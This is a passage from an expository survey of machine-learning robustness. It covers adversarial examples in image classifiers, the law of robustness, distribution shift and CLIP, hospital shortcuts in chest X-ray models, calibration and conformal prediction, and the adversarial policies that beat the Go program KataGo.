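With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each weak cue is almost useless on its own, but the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every value by 0.06 can move that mean to −0.03y, which makes the sign wrong about 99.9% of the time. The same shift can't change the sign of the strong cue, so a classifier that uses only that cue is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

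No classifier can have the best of both. Under attack, most cats have a strong cue for "cat" and weak cues for "dog". In unaltered data, that combination nearly always means a dog with a misleading strong cue, as 5% of dogs have. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can afford to get at most a fifth of those dogs wrong, so it must answer "dog" at least four times out of five when it meets this combination. It then misclassifies at least four fifths of the attacked cats that have a correct strong cue. In general,

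clean accuracy ≥ 1 − δ implies robust accuracy ≤ δ·p/(1 − p),

which gives at most 19% robust accuracy at 99% clean accuracy, and at most 76% at 96%. More training data would not help, because the conflict lies in the problem itself.

The two classes in this toy problem overlap, but classes of real photographs may not. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the gaps between classes in real collections. Any two CIFAR-10 training photographs from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about seven times the usual attack limit. If that gap held for all possible photographs, a classifier that always chose the nearest class would be perfectly accurate and would withstand changes of up to half the gap, about 27 intensity steps. Yang and colleagues therefore blame current training methods.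 The robust networks they tested did much better on their training photographs than on new ones, and a standard remedy for overfitting narrowed the difference.

This is a good argument against treating the trade-off as a law of nature, but it establishes less than it might seem to. Two photographs usually differ a lot in at least one of 3,072 values, so, apart from near-duplicates, the gaps would be wide even if someone had assigned the labels at random. A robust classifier may also exist and still be impossible to learn. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any number of training examples there is a family of two-class problems in which

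- a classifier with 100% robust accuracy exists for every problem
- a simple learning method always finds a classifier with 100% clean accuracy
- no learning method averages as much as 51% robust accuracy.

These problems are artificial, and real photographs could be easier. But the theorem fits results on CIFAR-10, where training on hundreds of millions of generated images has raised robust accuracy a great deal.

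A recent attempt to observe the trade-off directly is less convincing. In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted constant pixels between the real ones. This raised a network's clean accuracy from 90.47% to 95.63%, while its robust accuracy under PGD fell to zero. However, the original network's robust accuracy was only 0.07%, so it had almost no robustness to lose. Resetting the inserted pixels after the attack raised robust accuracy to 88.11%, but the attack wasn't adapted to the reset, and an attacker who knew about it would concentrate on the real pixels.

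### The law of robustness

Another explanation is that networks are too small to fit their training data smoothly. The usual measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant L, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

A small L keeps small perturbations from having large effects. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved what they call a universal law of robustness. For a model with p adjustable parameters that fits n noisy examples with d input values each, it states that, leaving out constants and logarithms,

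L ≥ √(nd/p).

Fitting n training examples with d input values each takes roughly n parameters. Fitting them smoothly, with L (the most the output can change per unit change in the input) at about 1, takes roughly nd. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs with 3,072 values each, so a plain fit takes about 50,000 parameters and a smooth one about 154 million.

The proof works by counting. In many dimensions, a smooth function stays close to its average on almost all inputs, so the chance that any one such function matches n noisy labels is only about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p different functions, so for one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L².

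The law depends on three main assumptions. The labels must contain noise that the model fits, small changes in the parameters must not change the function too abruptly, and the inputs must satisfy a condition called isoperimetry, which keeps smooth functions close to their average. Normal distributions satisfy isoperimetry, but photographs may not. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version by Wu and others that drops this condition, with a bound that grows as n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, so the more general law barely constrains image classifiers.

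The law also concerns how well a network fits its training examples, whereas robust accuracy is about new ones. Bubeck and Sellke called the link between the two an open problem, and More and colleagues have only begun to connect them. The law gives only a minimum size for a smooth network, so it doesn't guarantee that a large one will be smooth.

Still, fitting noise can make a network fragile. Nakkiran trained a network to tell nearly black pictures from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier for this task can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel value. After fitting 99.9% of its 10,000 training examples, wrong labels included, the network misclassified almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, before the network had fitted the wrong labels, it was robust.

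### All the images that a network calls a cat

Salvatore and colleagues start instead from the observation that networks confidently assign a vast range of meaningless images to familiar classes. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of images it assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. If the "cat" set extends throughout the space of possible images, every photograph of a dog is close to an image that the network confidently classifies as a cat.

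To sample the set, they start with an image of pure random noise, repeatedly adjust its pixels in the direction that raises the network's confidence in "cat", and stop when confidence passes 90%. They collect up to a million such images per class and measure how many directions they spread out in. If λ₁, …, λ_D are the variances of the samples along their D principal directions, the participation ratio is

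(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

It equals D if the samples vary equally in all directions, and 1 if they vary in only one. Two directions with variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2.

The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 0% robust accuracy, and about 10 for real photographs of one class. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs.

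The pattern also appears in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions instead of fixed classes. Salvatore and colleagues searched for images that matched a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom" about twice as well as real photographs typically match a simple caption. The images they found looked like noise and had a participation ratio above 135,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs. A caption of random letters gave a similar participation ratio.

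Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios, down to about 250, and noise images had to change more before these networks classified them as the target class. In one network with a robust accuracy of 71.07%, altering noise to fit the classes with the lowest ratios (between 80 and 140) produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

These findings are remarkable, but the dimension figure of 3,060 mainly reflects how little the starting images had to change, since a million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 before any adjustment. Needing so little change is itself a sign of fragility, but it means that the dimension and the distance from noise are not independent evidence. In the strict mathematical sense, the set has all 3,072 dimensions for any network whose confidence varies continuously, however robust, because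 a small enough change to any pixel leaves confidence above 90%.

The fixed 90% threshold also complicates the comparison. Ordinary networks often have at least 95% confidence in their answers on test photographs, but robust ones typically have only 60–70%. For robust networks, that threshold therefore selects unusually clear images, which could make their sets look smaller and more distant. A correlation across 18 networks also can't show whether a narrower set causes robustness or whether adversarial training produces both.

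Salvatore and colleagues support the causal reading with a simple model, in which the set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre. The expected squared distance from a random image is then approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. In their simulation it falls from about 500 for small d to about 50 when d = D. This shows that adding dimensions can bring a set closer to everything else. But an attack within the 8/255 limit can cover a squared distance of at most about 3, so the model does not reproduce adversarial examples of the usual size, and real perceptual manifolds need not resemble ellipsoids.

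### Whether people share the weakness

People also respond to some of the same changes, though far more weakly. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues found that people who saw pictures for less than a tenth of a second made more mistakes when the pictures had been altered to fool networks. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues reported in 2023 that the effect also occurs when people look for longer. When asked which of two altered pictures looked more like a cat, for example, people chose the one altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when the changes were very small. These were slight biases in forced choices, whereas a network can confidently misclassify a clear photograph.

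The overlap seems to grow as networks become more robust, since Bartoldson's team often made the same mistakes as their best network. This fits the idea that adversarial training removes cues that people ignore and leaves more of those they use. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the ignored cues may also help explain why networks beat people on some image tests.

### Which explanations fit together

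Several of these explanations describe parts of one process. The toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues is a near-linear sum of many weak cues, and the relabelling experiment is good evidence that real photographs contain such cues. Fitting noisy labels can add weaknesses specific to one network. The wide perceptual manifolds could be a result of these effects rather than a separate cause, since a network that responds to thousands of faint cues needs only a small change to an image of noise to classify it as a cat.

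Researchers disagree mainly about how much each cause matters and whether better training could remove it. If label noise were the main cause at the usual attack limit, correcting the labels in CIFAR-10 should make ordinary networks much more robust. The measurements by Crawford and colleagues suggest the gain would be small, since almost none of the successful attacks at 8/255 were specific to one network.

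To settle the dispute over accuracy, researchers would need to compare robust and ordinary networks of the same design, trained on the same images, as the training set grows. The gap in clean accuracy should keep shrinking if the trade-off comes from overfitting, but level off above zero if it comes from the photographs. To test whether wide perceptual manifolds cause fragility, researchers could train networks to narrow them without using adversarial examples, and then run adaptive attacks. None of the 18 networks was trained this way.

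## Image classifiers on pictures from new places

A classifier can also lose accuracy on unaltered photographs, even when researchers collect them by carefully repeating the original collection process.

### A second ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new ImageNet test set by the same method as the original. They collected pictures uploaded to the same photo-sharing site, Flickr, in a similar period, and showed them in grids of 48 to paid online workers, who ticked the ones that belonged to a given class. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who ticked it is its selection frequency. For every class, the researchers then sampled ten pictures whose selection frequencies matched those in the original test set, and checked the labels by hand. The resulting test set, ImageNetV2, contains 10,000 pictures.

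All the classifiers did worse on the new photographs. The best one's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and most others lost between 11 and 14 points. Chance variation in which 10,000 photographs were chosen explains at most about one point of each drop.

Overuse of the old test set does not seem to explain the drop in accuracy. For almost ten years, researchers had kept whatever scored best on the same photographs, so the scores might have held for little beyond those photographs. If so, the newest networks should have lost the most accuracy on the new test set, because they had gone through the most rounds of selection. They lost slightly less than the older ones, and each extra percentage point on the old test set came with about 1.1 points on the new one.

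Recht and colleagues attributed the drop in accuracy to slightly harder pictures. They drew two more test sets from the same pool, with higher selection frequencies. Accuracy fell by an average of 11.8 points on the main version, which had an average selection frequency of 0.73. It fell by 3.2 points at 0.85 and rose by 2.1 points at 0.93. Average accuracy therefore varied by about 14 points across the three sets, although all of them contain correctly labelled photographs from Flickr.

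Matching pictures on selection frequency also introduced a statistical bias. A picture that 60% of all workers would tick still has a 17% chance of getting at least eight ticks from ten workers. If the pool contains many such pictures, matching on measured frequencies lets in some that are harder than their measurements suggest. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) measured the frequencies again and corrected for this bias, which left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy unexplained, with an uncertainty of 1.5 points. ImageNetV2 is therefore weaker evidence that classifiers are fragile than the full drop suggests, and it better shows how much a test score depends on who picked the pictures.

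*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) deliberately changed the pictures much more. People usually photograph a television from the front and a teapot on a table, but ObjectNet's 50,000 photographs show objects with random backgrounds, rotations and camera angles. Of its 313 categories, 113 also occur in ImageNet. Classifiers' accuracy on ObjectNet was 40 to 45% lower than on other tests.

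Part of that drop comes from how the classifiers were tested. *ObjectNet Dataset* (Borji, 2020) argues that they had to name one object in a cluttered scene without a box showing which one. Borji also raised doubts about some labels but still found a substantial drop after allowing for them.

### Accuracy on the line

The near-perfect match between classifiers' rankings on the two ImageNet test sets is part of a more general pattern. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They plotted each classifier's accuracy on shifted photographs against its ordinary accuracy, using a standard rescaling of the percentages, and the points lay close to a straight line. Ordinary accuracy explained nearly all of the variation on ImageNetV2 and about 95% of it on ObjectNet.

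*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended this finding to more than 3,000 trained models and to tasks such as sorting satellite images from later years. Large and small networks, half-trained networks, and methods from before deep learning all fell on the same line for a given pair of CIFAR-10 test sets. Training a model on more photographs of the same kind raised its accuracy on both test sets but kept it on that line.

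Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line can arise. Give each classifier a skill s and each photograph a difficulty τ, and let the chance of a right answer be Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², then

accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

Applying the inverse of Φ to both sides makes accuracy on each test set linear in the skill s, so the two transformed accuracies are also linear in each other. Suppose σ = 1 and the new photographs are harder by 0.5 on average. A classifier with skill 1.5 falls from 85.6% to 76.0% accuracy, and one with skill 0.5 falls from 63.8% to 50.0%. The order stays the same and the better classifier loses less, as in the real data. Recht and colleagues stress that this model is an illustration and may not describe the true cause.

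The line changes what counts as robust. A network that scores higher on ObjectNet may just be a better network all round. Taori and colleagues therefore define effective robustness as the accuracy beyond what the line predicts:

ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_ordinary(f)),

where β is the line fitted to ordinary classifiers. For ImageNetV2, a straight fit by Recht and colleagues gives β(x) = 1.11x − 20.2, in percentage points. Their best network, at 82.9%, should score 71.8% on the new photographs. It scored 72.2%, so its effective robustness is just 0.4 points. A network with 76.2% ordinary accuracy should score 64.4%. If it scores 70.1% instead, its effective robustness is 5.7 points.

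Taori's collection included 86 networks that used a deliberate robustness method, such as adversarial training or noisy training pictures, and most did no better on the new pictures than their ordinary accuracy predicted. Adversarial training added 6.7 points of effective robustness on a test that takes the worst of several neighbouring video frames. But it lowered ordinary accuracy so much that the networks were 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than comparable networks without it. Only larger and more varied training data helped on several shifts, usually by one or two points. Even that was not reliable, since one network trained on 300 million images gained nothing.

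For photographs of everyday objects, a model's high accuracy on pictures from the same source as its training data predicts high accuracy on pictures from new sources, but it predicts very little for the one medical task in the set, which uses tissue slides from *WILDS*. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. Training on heavily altered copies of the slides reduced this spread but did not remove it.

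### Why CLIP left the line

In 2021, CLIP broke the pattern by a wide margin. OpenAI had trained this caption-matching model on 400 million pictures from the web. It can sort photographs into classes it was never specifically trained on, by choosing the class description that matches best. This is called zero-shot classification. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compares it with a strong conventional network, and with a version of CLIP whose final step was fitted to ImageNet's training photographs:

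| Test set | Conventional network | CLIP, fitted to ImageNet | CLIP, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 88.3% | 85.4% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 80.2% | 75.9% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 68.5% | 66.2% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-R (art, toys and other renditions) | 74.7% | 84.2% | 88.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 47.6% | 57.4% | 60.2% |

The 5.7-point example above comes from zero-shot CLIP. It makes twice as many mistakes as the conventional network on ImageNet but does better on ObjectNet and much better on drawings. Fitting CLIP to ImageNet raised its accuracy on that dataset by 9.2 points, roughly three years of progress at the time, but slightly lowered its average accuracy on the shifted sets.

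*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested which of the differences between CLIP and earlier networks made CLIP more robust. To test the effect of language, the researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, tags and descriptions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs and trained a CLIP model on those pairs. Its effective robustness was close to that of ordinary ImageNet networks. They then trained a network without any language model on 15 million web pictures, which were more varied than ImageNet's, and used the captions only to look up class names. This network performed as well as a CLIP model trained on the same pictures. Captions therefore helped only indirectly, by making it possible to train on pictures that nobody had labelled. Training on smaller random samples lowers accuracy without changing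 effective robustness, which rules out the number of pictures as the cause and leaves the kind of pictures as the explanation.

The CLIP model trained on ImageNet captions was only 31.5% accurate on ImageNet, so this comparison was made at low accuracy. Its conclusion also has two possible explanations. Varied pictures might teach a network more general features, or the web might contain many drawings, in which case ImageNet-Sketch was never a distribution shift for CLIP.

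Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, first found evidence for the second reading. A CLIP model classified about 35% of test sketches correctly when its training set contained nothing similar, and up to 69% when it contained a near copy. They then removed the 8.3 million training pictures that resembled a test sketch more closely than ImageNet's photographs do. Accuracy on sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%, whereas an ImageNet network with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would have scored about 14%. This seemed to be strong evidence that CLIP had learned general features.

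It was not, because the purge had removed sketches of dogs that resembled the test sketches of dogs and left in millions of other drawings. The follow-up by Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the whole style. They labelled 19,000 web pictures by hand as photographs, renditions (drawings, paintings, graphics) or unclear, trained a classifier to do the same, and set it to keep only pictures it was very sure about. This left 57 million photographs. They trained CLIP models on these and on other sets of the same size, and tested them on cleaned test sets:

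| 57 million training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million of them replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web pictures | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on drawings falls by more than half when the training set contains no drawings. But the model trained only on photographs lost no accuracy on photographs, and its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet was as high as that of models trained on random web pictures. So the second reading is largely right about drawings. The question is still open for new angles and backgrounds, because the filter did not check for them and the 57 million photographs surely include some, such as televisions seen from behind.

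These models are far less accurate than the original CLIP. But their drop in accuracy on drawings was about the same with 4 million training pictures as with 57 million, so more training data alone is unlikely to remove it. The original CLIP has the same weakness on images that are rare in its training data. It correctly read only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a beginner's dataset, while a simple linear classifier on raw pixels does better. Radford and colleagues found almost no similar images in CLIP's training data. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) likewise attributes part of CLIP's robustness to overlap between training and test data, and finds it weak against artificial distortions and attacks.

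By 2026, fitting such a model to a particular task mostly did not have to make it less robust. In *TRACER* (2026), a mid-sized CLIP model starts with 68.3% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 58.4% on five shifted sets. A standard method of fitting it to ImageNet raises these figures to 82.4% and 59.9%, and the paper's own method raises them to 82.8% and 64.1%. For most users, these gains should matter more than effective robustness, which still shrinks. Measured against the straight line for ImageNetV2, it drops from 6.3 points to 2.5 with the new method.

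### People and the newest models

The older tests are now a poor guide because web-scale training sets contain most of what once made them hard. *LAION-C* (2025) instead uses six kinds of distortion designed to be rare even on the web, and compares models with people tested in a laboratory. General-purpose models such as GPT-4o and Gemini found the distortions difficult, but the best image models matched or beat the best human participants. In earlier comparisons, people were clearly ahead.

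*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) found that people recognize objects at odd angles better than most of the AI models it tested. It used computer models of objects, rotated and shown without a background so that only the rotation could make them harder to recognize. Half of the pictures had been chosen because they fooled one particular network, which would bias the comparison against networks in general. On the other half, people were still nearly 100% accurate, while the best image-only network reached 82%. Most models that combine vision and language also did worse than people, but Gemini did not.

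*GestaltBench* (November 2026) is a harder test that measures whether models can combine local cues into one overall figure. With the same 60 items, questions and scoring, GPT-5.5 recognised 18.3%, GLM-5V-Turbo 28.3% and Qwen3.7-Plus 30.0%, compared with 66.7% for people. Only two people took that version, though the average over all 120 items was almost identical. The gap varies greatly by type of item. On one type, the best model scored 88% and people scored 71%, while on another the best model scored 18% and people scored 89%.

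None of this can strictly be called distribution shift, because nobody outside the companies knows what these models were trained on. This is now a problem for the whole line of research. Testers could check whether a kind of picture was new to a network trained on ImageNet, but they can't do that for current commercial models. A failure on unusual pictures is still informative, but a success may only mean that the training data included similar pictures.

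### X-rays and the hospital they came from

Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, point out that medical image collections inherently differ in patients, imaging protocols and equipment. Classifiers can learn these differences as shortcuts, which are cues that predict the answer in the training data but not in general. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists textures, backgrounds and clinical habits among known shortcuts, and notes that average accuracy can be high even when results for some groups of patients are very poor.

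In 2018, John Zech and colleagues published the standard demonstration that image classifiers can do worse on pictures from new places. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University to train and test networks that detect pneumonia. They evaluated the networks by AUC, the probability that a random X-ray with the disease gets a higher score than a random one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A network trained on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two places and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

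Much of the higher figure came from recognising the hospital. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from NIH. Consider a program that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one:

- A random X-ray with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai about 91% of the time.
- A random X-ray without it comes from NIH about 80% of the time.
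- The program therefore ranks 0.91 × 0.80, or 73%, of such pairs correctly.
- In another 25% both X-rays come from the same hospital, and these ties count half.

Ranking chest X-rays only by the pneumonia rate at their hospital gives an AUC of about 0.86 for detecting pneumonia. A network can easily learn to identify the hospital, since one that Zech's team trained to do so was right more than 99.9% of the time.

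They also tested the cause directly by discarding X-rays until the two hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia. A network trained on this balanced set did about as well in Indiana as on the two hospitals it was trained on. When they instead made the disease ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network scored higher on those two hospitals, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. These results are stronger evidence than the drop alone, which could have meant Indiana's X-rays were harder to read.

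Early systems for detecting COVID-19 were a more extreme case. Many learned from positive X-rays collected in one place and negative ones from another, so they could tell the two apart by recognizing where an X-ray came from. In 2021 Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee rebuilt such systems. The systems' AUC was nearly perfect on held-out X-rays from the same collections but fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 on X-rays from elsewhere. The researchers mapped which pixels influenced the answer, and trained a second network to turn positive X-rays into negative-looking ones and back. Both methods suggested that the systems used text markers and the edges of the image as well as the lungs. An ordinary held-out test could not have caught this, because the markers were in the test X-rays too.

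Later work suggests that the problem is common, though usually milder. In 2024, Cathy Ong Ly and colleagues examined 13 medical datasets, including X-rays, CT scans and heart recordings, and found that shortcuts inflated performance estimates by up to 20% on average. They proposed a correction that predicted accuracy at new sites to within about 4%.

A 2025 German study of breast screening by Nora Eisemann and colleagues was more encouraging. It covered 463,094 women at 12 sites. Radiologists who used an AI system found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and did not call back more women for further tests. The radiologists chose when to use the system, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways the analysis missed. The study also measured how radiologists performed with the software, not how the software performed alone. A doctor who sees the same picture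 can overrule an answer based on a marker in the corner, a check that the COVID-19 tests lacked.

Several methods estimate how accurate a system will be at a new hospital from the network's outputs alone, before anyone has labelled local X-rays. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that these methods fail on datasets where a strong shortcut separates the groups, and work much better when the groups differ without one. Since a shortcut is what the hospital most needs to detect, it is safer to measure accuracy on a few hundred labelled local X-rays.

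### Whether a classifier knows it is out of its depth

In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large test of calibration under shift, using increasingly distorted photographs. Calibration got worse as the distortion grew, for every method they tried. Temperature scaling, a popular fix that rescales a network's confidence values using held-out photographs, worked well on ordinary photographs but poorly on distorted ones. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, held up best.

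Calibration has improved in newer networks. Matthias Minderer and colleagues reported in 2021 that the best image networks then available were well calibrated on ordinary photographs, and that larger ones tended to be better calibrated than smaller ones on images that differed from the training data. But this is little evidence of how networks handle completely new kinds of input. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) compared six methods on artificial two-class data with known true probabilities. All six were reasonably well calibrated on ordinary test data, but none of the four based on neural networks reliably became uncertain far from the training data. The study used only three small datasets, and the researchers warn against generalising from it.

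They also explain why good calibration doesn't guarantee caution. Suppose N training examples fall in some region, and s of them belong to class 1. One family of estimates for the probability of class 1 is

(s + a) / (N + 2a),

where a larger value of a pulls the estimate towards one half. With a = 0 the estimate is simply the observed frequency, which is right on average. After a single example of class 1, however, it gives 100% for class 1, with no uncertainty at all. With a = 1 it gives 2/3. In a region with thousands of examples the choice of a hardly matters, and those regions dominate any calibration score. The score therefore reveals almost nothing about how a method behaves where data are scarce.

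Out-of-distribution detection addresses this more directly by flagging unfamiliar inputs. The simplest version, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2016, flags an input when the network's confidence in its top prediction is below a threshold. Other methods use the network's internal features to measure how far an input is from the training data. A third approach trains a model of what normal pictures look like and flags improbable ones, but Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2018 that such models, trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, rated photographs of house numbers as more probable than CIFAR-10 photographs.

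Alarms for unfamiliar inputs work best when the input is obviously foreign, such as a photograph of a cat sent to an X-ray system. An X-ray from another hospital is harder to flag because it looks like any other X-ray, and the shortcut that misleads the classifier may be one small marker. Classifiers can also be right about unfamiliar inputs, so flagging every drawing would have meant rejecting many of CLIP's correct answers.

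Conformal prediction offers an actual guarantee. Instead of one answer, it gives a list of classes that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%:

1. Set aside some labelled photographs that played no part in training, for example 99.
2. Score each one as 1 minus the network's confidence in the correct class.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. For n photographs and an allowed error rate α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
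4. For a new photograph, list every class whose score is at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, that means every class with a confidence of at least 0.15.

If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its correct class is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This proof holds for any network, but a bad one produces long lists.

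It requires that the new photograph be exchangeable with the 99, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely. Distribution shift breaks this assumption, even when no camera is new. Suppose 80% of the set-aside photographs come from camera A, where the lists contain the right class 95% of the time, and 20% come from camera B, where they do so 70% of the time. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, as guaranteed. If camera B later supplies 80% of the photographs, coverage falls to 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%.

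Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 how to restore the guarantee by giving more weight to set-aside photographs of the kind that has become more common. The method works only if the user knows how the mix has changed and the relation between pictures and labels has stayed the same. If the set-aside data has no examples from a particular camera or hospital, there is nothing to reweight, so someone has to label new pictures from it before the guarantee applies there.

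## A superhuman Go program that loses to weak opponents

The strongest public program for the board game Go loses to opponents that a novice can beat. This happens even though *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes Go as a favourable case for robustness. An image classifier makes one decision about each picture, while a Go program makes a hundred or more per game, looks ahead before each one, and learns by playing against an opponent that is trying to win. The best programs play far better than any human, and an attacker can only make legal moves. Robustness also need not reduce ordinary skill, since a perfect player would do well against everyone.

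In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid of points. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties, and a player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

### How KataGo chooses a move

David Wu published the program, KataGo, in 2019. Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible next move, called the policy, and an estimate of who will win, called the value. KataGo then explores possible continuations. At each step it follows the move with the highest

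average value + α × policy probability × √n / (1 + m),

where n is the number of positions examined so far beyond the current one, m is the number of those that begin with this move, and α is a constant. Suppose that α = 1 and n = 100. A move with an average value of 0.60, a policy probability of 0.5 and 60 positions scores 0.68. A move with an average value of 0.50, a probability of 0.3 and only 9 positions scores 0.80, so the search tries that one next.

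Each pass through this procedure, called a visit, usually adds one position, which the network evaluates. After a set number of visits, KataGo usually plays the move it has examined most. It learns by playing itself. Training adjusts the policy to match the search results and the value to match the game results. Search can correct many of the network's mistakes, but it relies on the network to suggest moves and evaluate the resulting positions. If the network misjudges a family of positions in the same way, averaging its evaluations of them does not remove the error.

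*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates the rating of KataGo's strongest network in mid-2022 on a scale where the best human had 3,845 points. Without search, the network would have about 2,740 points, like a weak professional. With 512 visits per move, it would have about 4,500 and would be expected to win about 98% of games against the best human. The estimate relies on a chain of matches between programs, one of which had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. It also assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C.

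### Training an opponent to beat one program

Ratings describe average results against ordinary opponents. The worst case is

worst-case win rate = min over opponents q of the probability that KataGo beats q.

Nobody can check every opponent, but any opponent that beats KataGo sets an upper limit on this figure. Wang and colleagues searched for one by training an adversarial policy, a program whose only purpose is to beat one particular opponent. They changed KataGo's own training method in three ways:

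- The adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learns only from its own moves.
- When its search reaches a position where KataGo would move, it runs KataGo's network to predict the reply.
- It starts against early, weak versions of KataGo, and faces stronger versions and more search as its win rate rises.

The attacker can run KataGo's network on any position but can't see its weights. The adversary's own network is small and needs about a fiftieth of the computation per position.

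The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search, by getting it to end the game too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. People then agree on which stones are as good as captured and remove them before counting, but the rules in these games counted every stone left on the board. KataGo passed when a person would have judged it far ahead, but it lost under these rules.

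Many readers objected that this was a quirk of scoring. Tony Wang, a co-author, partly conceded the point in an online comment, where he promised further attacks with "no weird rule technicalities". The researchers argue that KataGo had trained on these rules, and that they had set it to use them and turned off its optional features for human-style play. KataGo therefore made a real mistake, but a minor one. With only eight visits per move, it lost 15% of games to the standard version of this adversary, and with 32 it was safe. The exploit never worked against KataGo at superhuman strength.

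### The ring that KataGo misjudges

Wang and colleagues then blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while doing so could still change the result, and trained a new adversary. It found a different weakness, which doesn't depend on how the players count:

1. The adversary places a small group of stones that looks as good as lost.
2. KataGo surrounds this group, and its own stones join up into a ring.
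3. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside.
4. It fills the ring's last liberties and captures all of it, which usually decides the game.

In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. The encirclement took more than a hundred moves, and until move 189 KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that even a player with a few months' experience might find. In such games, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% most of the time and often collapses only one move before the capture.

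| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Although the last two figures are uncertain by more than ten percentage points, it is clear that search helps, but far too little to remove the weakness. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

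The adversary also learned to set traps further ahead. KataGo made its decisive mistake about 6.4 moves before the capture in games with less search, and 8.4 moves before in games with ten million visits. Each extra move multiplies the number of continuations that the search may have to examine.

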